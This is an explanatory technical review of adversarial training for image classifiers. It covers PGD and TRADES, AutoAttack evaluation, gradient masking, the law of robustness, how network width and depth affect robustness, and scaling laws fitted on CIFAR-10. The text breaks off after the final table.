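# Architecture and model design in adversarially trained image classifiers

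## Adversarial training and how its results are measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier picks the wrong class. In adversarial training, the best-tested defence, the developer attacks every batch of training images and fits the network to the altered versions. Croce and Hein re-tested more than fifty published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), and the most robust ones on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) had been trained with variants of this method.

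The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the network's design, the loss, the amount of data and when training stops. Published studies often vary several of these at once.

### The min-max objective

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so attacks are restricted to a perturbation budget, ε. Most work uses the ℓ∞ norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a colour value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. On ImageNet, which has many more images at higher resolution, it is 4/255. Some studies instead use the ℓ2 norm, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

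Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as two nested optimizations:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ denotes the weights of the network f, x an image, y its correct class, δ the perturbation and L the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. E is the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

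Neither the inner maximization nor the outer minimization can be solved exactly for a deep network, so it was not obvious that the scheme would work. Mądry and colleagues started the inner search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many distinct maxima with almost the same loss, so one run of the search is about as good as another. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer minimization. Its assumptions do not strictly hold for these networks, but in practice the adversarial loss fell steadily. A one-step attack takes less computation, but networks trained against it at ε = 8/255 overfitted to that attack and had no robustness to a multi-step one.

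### One training iteration and its cost

The multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ten steps of size 2/255 within ε = 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) also uses this setting.

1. Add a small random perturbation, within the budget, to each image in the batch.
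2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The weights stay fixed.
3. Keep only the sign of that gradient and move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: put any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back at the boundary.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten.
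6. Compute the training loss on the perturbed images and update the weights.

Suppose a colour value starts at 100 and the random perturbation takes it to 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the next two steps take the value to 105 and 107. The third takes it to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The value then stays at 108 unless the gradient's sign flips. Ten steps can cover 20/255, more than the 16/255 between the two ends of the allowed range, so the search can reach either end from any random start.

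Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation in an adversarial training iteration in units of one forward pass. An ordinary iteration takes about 3 units, 1 for the forward pass and about 2 for the backward pass. Each attack step takes about 2, because its backward pass computes gradients only for the image and not for the weights, so ten steps take about 20. The training loss they used, TRADES, needs one more forward pass for the attack and 6 units for the weight update, because it processes both the clean and the perturbed images. The total is about 27 units, nine times an ordinary iteration. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of robust fine-tuning, rounds the factor to ten. Adversarial training multiplies any added forward-pass computation in the same way, which is why size and compute matter more in this field than in ordinary image classification.

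### TRADES

The min-max objective trains on perturbed images only. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that the robust error splits into two parts: the errors on clean images, and the errors on images that the network gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

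CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities on the perturbed image x′ are from those on the clean image x, and is zero when they agree. The attack searches for the x′ that maximizes the KL term. Because the gradient of this term is zero at x, the original algorithm starts by adding a tiny amount of random noise to x.

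The weight β sets the balance between the two kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β. As β rose from 0.1 to 5, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. On MNIST, the handwritten digit dataset, clean accuracy barely changed, which they attributed to the task being easier.

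They also built a toy example in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Points lie on a line, and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a flip. If a classifier always gives the same answer, its clean error and robust error are both 50%.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

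Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein later measured 44.0% for the published model using a stronger set of attacks.

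AutoAttack is now the standard test. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or when the best loss has stalled. Each time they halve the step, they return to the best point found so far. One version maximizes cross-entropy. The other maximizes the "difference of logits ratio", which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help,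 with up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so researchers have no opportunity to tune it badly against their own defences. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty for 8 of them.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned the test into a public leaderboard, with fixed budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A model may enter only if

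- its output has, in general, non-zero gradients with respect to the input,
- its forward pass is deterministic,
- and it does not run an optimization loop while classifying.

Models that break these conditions tend to make standard attacks fail without being more robust. The conditions also exclude some real architectural ideas, such as layers that add random noise, and the maintainers accept that bias to get results they can trust. An entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, on which the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without weights is labeled "unverified" and can stay only temporarily. The leaderboard also shows any lower accuracy found by another attack.

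*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind, though it lists no ordinarily trained networks, so that the cost in clean accuracy is hard to see. For questions of architecture it has a further limitation, since each row bundles a network with its data and training recipe. In the 2021 edition a network 70 layers deep held first place on CIFAR-10 with 66.6%, and one 106 layers deep and equally wide held third with 64.6%. This says nothing about depth, because the first had extra training images and the other did not. (The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024.)

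### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack follow gradients, and a network can have many adversarial examples but gradients that don't help an attacker find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Croce and Hein show that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant is enough to cause it. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. One published CIFAR-10 model with very large scores kept 79.7% accuracy when their PGD variant used the cross-entropy loss and 41.2% when it used the ratio loss, which does not depend on the scale of the scores.

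A designer can cause gradient masking without intending to. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces it to non-differentiable or numerically unstable operations, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences examined in the paper relied on these effects, and its attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. For non-differentiable layers, the attacks ran the network forward as usual and used a smooth approximation only on the backward pass. For random layers, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

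They also listed warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to gradients does better than one with it;
- an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The absence of these signs does not prove that a defence's gradients are sound, though later papers treated it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defences with masked gradients pass the checklist.

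A new defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of how that defence works. Such attacks are easy to get wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive evaluations, and concluded that the procedure cannot be automated. AutoAttack, an automated evaluation, can also overestimate robustness. It cut the robust accuracy of one 2020 model from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, and the RobustBench maintainers then got it down to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack thirty times. The software now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The AutoAttack figure is usually close to the lowest anyone can find for a plain convolutional network, but it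 may not be for a network with an unusual added module.

### Robust overfitting

Past a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. This effect is called robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, more epochs rarely hurt. The standard remedy is early stopping, in which the developer tracks robust accuracy on held-out images and keeps the weights that scored highest. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that early stopping alone made the original PGD training match the best methods of the time. The problem shrinks with a great deal of extra data, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that with 20 million generated images the best weights came at the end of the run. Because of robust overfitting, comparing one network's final weights with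 another's best weights can show a difference that has nothing to do with either design.

### The networks

Most of the evidence comes from one family, the wide residual network, which *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) introduced. A residual network is a chain of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. The CIFAR version starts with a 3×3 convolution, a layer that computes each output value from a 3×3 neighbourhood of the image across all channels (a channel is one grid of values; a colour picture has three). Three stages of blocks follow, at resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. Each block contains two 3×3 convolutions. Before each convolution, the block applies batch normalization, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance over the current batch of images, and then the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

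In WRN-d-k, d is the depth and k is the widening factor. A network with n blocks in each stage has depth 6n + 4, and its stages have 16k, 32k and 64k channels. A 3×3 convolution with c channels in and c out has 9c² weights, so the parameter count grows roughly linearly with depth and quadratically with width. The figure below for WRN-28-10 comes from *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018), and the others come from Bartoldson and colleagues.

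| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels in the three stages | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 4 | 64, 128, 256 | 6 |
| WRN-82-4 | 13 | 64, 128, 256 | 20 |
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 160, 320, 640 | 36.5 |
| WRN-28-12 | 4 | 192, 384, 768 | 53 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 256, 512, 1024 | 267 |

The main alternative to convolutional networks on ImageNet is the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Each layer applies attention, which updates every patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. Even in the first layer, a patch's vector can therefore depend on any other patch, whereas a convolution combines only nearby positions. A small fully connected network then processes each vector separately. Vision transformers replace batch normalization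 with layer normalization, which rescales the values within one vector without using the other images in the batch.

Many arguments about architecture use the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a network's output to change in its input. If the constant is 10, a perturbation of size 0.03 can move the output by at most 0.3. If the correct class leads by too much for such a shift to reverse, no attack with a perturbation of that size or smaller succeeds. Multiplying the constants of layers applied in sequence gives an upper bound on their combined constant, though the bound is often very loose.

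### What the architecture changes and what the recipe changes

Mądry and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of allowed perturbations, the lowest value the min-max objective can reach depends entirely on the architecture. The architecture determines which functions the weights can express and how much computation each forward pass takes. It also affects how informative the gradients are for the attacks used in training and at test time.

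The training recipe determines which of the functions available to a network it ends up with. The recipe includes the loss and its β, the number of attack steps, the data, the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), any averaging of weights over time, and the stopping rule. Recipe and architecture interact, since a learning rate that suits a convolutional network may suit a transformer badly. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* criticizes earlier benchmarks for using the same values for every network, and tunes them for each configuration instead. A matched comparison trains architectures of similar size or compute with the same recipe or equally tuned ones, and runs the same attack on all of them. Changing β alone raised the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained by 24 points, though it lowered clean accuracy somewhat, so without a matched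 comparison, a gain of one or two points from a new block is weak evidence that the block helps.

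## Why robust networks need more parameters

Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification takes a more complicated decision boundary than ordinary classification, and so a larger network. In their illustration, a straight line separates two classes of points in the plane. The perturbations that the ℓ∞ budget allows form a square around each point, and the line cuts through some of these squares. A robust classifier's decision boundary has to bend around all of them.

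### Capacity experiments

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how network size affects robustness on MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. The paper repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each size on clean images, on one-step adversarial examples and on PGD examples. When trained on clean images, the small networks classified clean digits accurately, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. No attack can change a constant prediction, and the small networks apparently could not represent a more accurate classifier that also withstood the attack.

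Networks above a certain size avoided this collapse. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) estimates from the published curves that robust accuracy jumps from about 10%, chance level for ten digits, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, then climbs slowly to about 95% at 3 million.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide. The wider network had a lower adversarial training loss, and attacks computed on one network transferred less well to another as capacity grew. Because they tested only two widths, the experiment cannot show where the gains from width level off.

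In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) did the corresponding experiment with depth on ImageNet. They trained residual networks of 152 to 638 layers on adversarial images only, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 (four times today's usual one) and 30 attack steps per training iteration, and adjusted batch normalization in the last ten epochs. They then tested the networks with a 2,000-step PGD attack that pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

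| Layers | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1 | 42.2 |
| 200 | 63.5 | 43.8 |
| 338 | 65.4 | 44.6 |
| 518 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| 638 | 67.2 | 46.7 |

When Xie and Yuille trained networks adversarially, going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of accuracy under attack. When they trained the same networks on clean images, the extra layers added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy. They concluded that even a 152-layer network underfits adversarial images.

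The absolute numbers aren't comparable with current leaderboard figures, because an attack that targets one random class is easier to withstand than one that can choose the most vulnerable class. Depth, parameters and compute also grew together, so the table supports the claim that larger networks do better, but it doesn't show whether using the same parameters for extra width would have helped more.

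### The law of robustness

Experiments like these cannot rule out that a better training method could make a small network robust. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain assumptions, no training method can make a small model fit its data and also have an output that changes slowly with its input.

Ordinarily a model needs about n parameters to fit n data points, one unknown per equation. Bubeck and Sellke showed that, under certain assumptions, a smooth fit takes about nd, where d is the dimension of the inputs. They consider n independent training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), with labels between −1 and 1, and a class of functions with p parameters.

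- **Bounded parameters.** The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the function only a little. Without a limit of this kind, a single huge number could index a list of all smooth functions.
- **Isoperimetry.** A function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Precisely, for every bounded f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy this when suitably scaled, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
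- **Label noise.** The variance of the label given the input, averaged over inputs, is some σ² above zero. If the labels had no noise, a smooth function in the class might fit them perfectly, and no lower bound on its size could hold.

Under these assumptions, with high probability over the training data, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − η satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ C · (η/σ) · √(nd/p)

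up to logarithmic factors. Here η is the distance by which the fit goes below the noise level, and C is a constant. For a Lipschitz constant of order 1, p must therefore be of order nd.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are pure noise, +1 or −1 at random.

1. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. By isoperimetry its values cluster around their mean, within a distance of about L/√d. It cannot often be near +1 and also often be near −1, so it takes one of these values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²).
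2. Roughly half the labels are +1 and half are −1. To fit them all, f must hit its rare value about n/2 times on independent inputs. The probability of that is at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving constants aside.
3. The class contains infinitely many functions, but because they vary smoothly with p bounded parameters, a finite grid of about exp(p) of them comes close to every one, again up to logarithms.
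4. The chance that any function on the grid fits the data is then at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

Real labels are part signal and part noise. The full proof first shows that any function with training error below σ² must correlate with the label noise, then bounds that correlation in the same way.

The bound is close to the best possible for the distributions Bubeck and Sellke consider. Placing a smooth bump on every training point, scaled by its label, fits the data exactly with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 and n(d + 1) parameters. With a smaller number of parameters p, projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions and placing the bumps there gives a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p).

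The theorem gives little guidance on the shape of a network. For networks of depth D it gives a bound of √(nd/(Dp)), which appears to favour depth, but D almost disappears from the bound if the product of the layers' norms stays polynomially bounded. If all but s of the weights are zero, s replaces p up to a logarithmic factor. Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, does not avoid the bound unless the large network is exponentially large.

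*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops two of the original assumptions, including isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, functions with several outputs, such as a classifier's scores.

### The numbers for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. WRN-28-4 has 6 million parameters, 1/26 of nd, and WRN-70-16 has 267 million, 1.7 times nd. If p is the number of parameters, √(nd/p) is 5.1 for the small network and 0.76 for the large one. These values alone do not show that the small network cannot be smooth or that the large one has just enough parameters.

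The theorem's constants are too weak to support this reading. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* gives the factor in front of the square root as η/512. Even with c = 1 and the logarithms ignored, the theorem then guarantees only that WRN-28-4 has a Lipschitz constant above 0.01, which rules out nothing of interest. The same version requires nη² ≥ 4096·log(16/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 50,000 images and δ = 5%, η has to be at least 0.69. Since η cannot exceed the label variance, more than a fifth of ±1 labels would have to be wrong. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the noise as the error of good ordinary models, but the wide network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified under 5% of CIFAR-10 when trained on clean images. Proof constants are often loose, and the truth may be closer to √(nd/p). The theorem does establish how the bound scales with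 n, d and p.

The right value of d is just as uncertain. Natural images fill only a small part of pixel space, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an effective dimension well below the number of pixels. They cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If 40 were also right for CIFAR-10, nd would be 2 million and WRN-28-4 would have three times the parameters it needs. (A set of images confined to a small region can also behave as if its dimension were higher, so these estimates may be too low for this purpose.)

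Bubeck and Sellke made such estimates themselves and called the exercise "highly speculative". For MNIST they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. The experiments of Mądry and colleagues put the change at 0.2 to 3 million, so the law's prediction was much better than that of the classical rule of one parameter per data point. For ImageNet they assumed a dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and got 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because nobody had trained a large enough network. But they also cite an estimate of 40 for the effective dimension, and with that value the same formula gives 560 million parameters, a size already in use.

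Synthetic data also makes n uncertain. For the 20 million generated images of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, nd is 61 billion, or 230 times the number of parameters in WRN-70-16. These images improve robustness in practice, although the law would make robustness much harder to achieve if n counted all of them. The law applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level, and a network trained on 20 million images may not fit its labels that closely. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could also avoid the law's conclusion by halting training once the error reaches the noise level. The theorem concerns training error and the worst-case slope in the ℓ2 norm, while the benchmarks measure test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between these quantities an open problem.

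### Width, accuracy and stability

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that whether a wider network is more robust, as the evidence so far suggests, depends on the training recipe. They defined perturbation stability as the share of images whose prediction no allowed perturbation can change, whether or not that prediction is correct. Robust accuracy is the share of images that are both correctly classified and stable.

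One study trained WRN-34 networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, varying the network width and the weight β on the robustness term of the loss, with three runs per setting. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | β | Clean accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 6 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| WRN-34-1 | 9 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 48.0 |
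| WRN-34-5 | 6 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| WRN-34-5 | 12 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 |
| WRN-34-10 | 6 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At β = 6, the value in the original TRADES recipe, wider networks have higher clean accuracy but lower stability. The widest network's predictions are stable but wrong on 13% of all images, and correct but unstable on 31%. A larger β makes every network more stable, and the best β grows with width, from 9 to 12 to 18.

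Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability through the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss within the perturbation budget around an image. A wide network fits the labels more easily, which lowers the clean loss, but its output can also change faster. For very wide fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they proved that the slope is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. This upper bound grows with width, but the slope itself may not, so their measurements are stronger evidence. Throughout training, they recorded the largest input gradient over the ten attack steps, and it was generally larger in wider networks.

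Width did not clearly reduce robust accuracy even at a fixed β. At β = 6, WRN-34-10 was 0.3 points behind WRN-34-5 under PGD, but ahead under FAB (52.7% against 52.1%) and Square Attack (57.6% against 56.8%). There is better evidence that wide networks need a larger β. Raising β from 6 to 18 improved WRN-34-10 by 1.4 points under FAB but barely improved WRN-34-5. When a similar weight was added to the original PGD training, raising it from 1 to 2, the largest value tried, increased WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD from 50.1% to 55.8%.

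Width-adjusted regularization (WAR) reduces the compute needed to tune β, the weight on the robustness term, for a wide network. The developer first tunes β on a thin network and records the ratio of the clean loss to the robustness term at the end of training. While the wide network trains, WAR raises β whenever the ratio is below the recorded value and lowers it whenever the ratio is above. In one example, the thin network took 18 GPU-hours and the recorded ratio was 30. For WRN-34-10, β then settled at 16.4 and accuracy under PGD was 56.5%, compared with 56.4% from a full search of six training runs. WAR took 50 GPU-hours in total, while the full search took 192.

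The WAR network reached 54.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES model of the same size. Wu and colleagues took the TRADES figure from the leaderboard and used a different learning-rate schedule for their own network, so WAR may not account for the whole difference. Their networks trained with extra unlabeled images provide a better test of width. Doubling the width of WRN-28-10 in that setting raised AutoAttack accuracy from 60.0% to 61.8%.

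With the best β for each width, robust accuracy under PGD rises from 48.0% at widening factor 1 to 55.6% at 5 and 56.4% at 10. The first increase in width multiplies the number of parameters by about 25, and the second by about 4. With β fixed at 6, widening the network beyond 5 would have appeared useless. The next section uses fitted scaling laws to describe how fast the returns diminish when data and compute also grow.

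### Theory in which extra parameters do harm

Other theorists have found settings where overparametrization, having more parameters than data points, makes robustness worse. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analysed a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so adversarial training adjusts only the N second-layer weights. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a linear function plus noise, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε. They derived an exact formula for the test error under attack when N, the number of data points n and the input dimension d all grow in proportion. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched it closely.

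Without an attacker, the error peaks where the number of parameters N equals the number of data points n, and it is lowest with infinitely many parameters. With an attacker, the peak moves to larger N, and the best network often has a finite size. In some settings with a weak attacker (ε = 0.1) and at least 100 data points per dimension, the error rises with every added parameter. With ε = 1 or more, the trained network does worse than always predicting zero, whatever its size, which Hassani and Javanmard found somewhat surprising. Even the true linear function does no better than zero at ε = 1, because the attacker can shift its output by as much as the standard deviation of its signal.

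Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, set out to reconcile the conflicting results. They studied fully connected ReLU networks under a plain squared loss, without adversarial training, and measured how much a random ℓ2 perturbation changes the output on average. Most of their results assume "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values. For a network of width m and depth L, with d inputs and o outputs, under the common He initialization, the change per unit of perturbation is at most of order

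√(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

The bound first grows with m because of the square root, then the exponential reduces it to a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak near m = L³/2, or a width of 500 for ten layers if the hidden constants are 1. In this analysis, adding width harms robustness until the network reaches that peak and helps after it.

The effect of depth depends on the size of the initial weights. ReLU discards about half of the signal's energy at each layer. He initialization compensates for this loss, and the bound on sensitivity then worsens polynomially with depth. LeCun initialization gives the weights half the variance of He initialization, which multiplies the bound by about 0.71 for each extra layer. But the initial output shrinks along with the sensitivity, so a small change can still flip a decision if the class scores are close together. Beyond lazy training,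 Zhu and colleagues could analyze only two-layer networks, where width improved robustness.

| Result | Network | Training | Measure | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Any class with bounded parameters | Any that fits noisy labels | Lipschitz constant | More parameters allow a smaller constant |
| Wu and colleagues (theorem) | Very wide, fully connected | Weights stay near their start | Upper bound on the slope within ε | Grows as the square root of width |
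| Hassani and Javanmard | Two layers, the first random | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Test error under attack | More parameters often hurt |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fully connected | Clean, mostly lazy | Upper bound on the average change under random perturbation | Width hurts, then helps; depth varies |

None of these four results covers a convolutional network trained against ℓ∞ attacks on images. Hassani and Javanmard's comes closest to adversarial training. They argue that it is compatible with the law of robustness, despite appearing to contradict it directly, because the law assumes a model that fits its training data, and a robust model may perform better if it doesn't. A network with too few parameters to fit every noisy label can still have a small Lipschitz constant and a low error under attack.

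In their data, the target is linear, so a robust predictor does not have to learn the complicated boundary that Mądry and colleagues gave as the reason for needing capacity. Extra features mostly give the network more ways to fit noise. On MNIST, by contrast, the small networks failed because they could not learn to tell the digits apart at all under PGD training.

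## How model size, data and compute trade off

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger network and more training images, because a larger network uses more compute per image. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to study this choice on CIFAR-10. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss of a training run from quantities such as network size and dataset size, so small runs can guide the settings of a large one.

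### The training runs

They trained eight wide residual networks, from WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to WRN-82-16 with 316 million. The training images came from diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in steps. Different generators and step counts gave seven levels of image quality, measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance). FID compares the mean and covariance of the features that a fixed pretrained network computes for real and generated images, and it is 0 when these statistics match. The worst generator had an FID of 35.54 and the best 1.65.

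Datasets ranged from 5 to 100 million images for four of the generators and from 5 to 30 million for the other three. Each network saw almost every image only once. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the TRADES weight at 5 and adjusted only the learning rate and batch size to the size of the dataset. They measured the TRADES loss on test images after a 40-step PGD attack. This attack takes much less compute than AutoAttack and usually gives an accuracy about one percentage point higher.

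### The fitted formula

For a network with N parameters that sees D images, the formula is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

A larger network reduces the first term and more data the second. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. (This β is an exponent, not the TRADES weight.) Image quality enters through B′ and E′:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. A positive ε means that worse images raise the loss floor, from 0.48 at FID 0 to 0.56 at FID 1.65 and 0.67 at FID 6.79. A negative ζ means that worse images also shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less. Because α and β are small, halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images.

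Bartoldson and colleagues fitted five of the constants on the best images and the two quality constants on images from three other generators. The formula then predicted the losses for two held-out generators. It failed on the images with FID 35.54, which required a more complex formula in which poor data stops helping beyond a certain amount.

### Compute-optimal size

One training run takes about 7,822 · N · D floating-point operations (FLOPs), compared with the usual figure of 6 · N · D for language models. The factor is so large because of the attack steps and because a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image.

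The first method of finding the best network size for a budget uses no formula for the loss:

1. Plot the loss of every run against the compute it has used.
2. At each level of compute, pick the run with the lowest loss and note its N and D.
3. Fit straight lines to the logarithms of N and D against the logarithm of compute. The slopes are the exponents.

For the lowest-quality images, the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore 5.4 times larger, but the best dataset has only 1.9 times as many images. For images with an FID of 1.76, the exponents are 0.56 and 0.43, so the factors are 3.6 and 2.7.

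The second method minimizes the formula for L with N · D fixed by the compute budget. It gives exponents of 0.48 for N and 0.52 for D whatever the image quality, although quality does affect the optimal network size at a given budget. By the published constants, the optimal network is 2.8 times as large for images with an FID of 14 as for images with an FID of 1.65. The two methods differ on whether size or data should grow faster when the images are good, but both imply that the best earlier network on CIFAR-10 was too large for its data.

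Loss changes slowly with network size near the optimum. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, and it uses half as much compute per classification.

### What the law produced

The earlier best was the WRN-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack (a version with modified blocks had reached 71.1%). With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% by training WRN-82-8, which has less than a third of the parameters, on more images. Their largest network, WRN-94-16, reached 73.7%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

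The table shows how the formula accounts for these results at an FID of 1.65, where the floor E′ is 0.56 for all three networks. The predicted accuracies use a straight line that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to convert loss into accuracy.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Images seen (millions) | A/N^α | B′/D^β | Predicted accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
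| WRN-70-16 (earlier best) | 267 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | about 340 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 500 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 73.6 | 73.7 |

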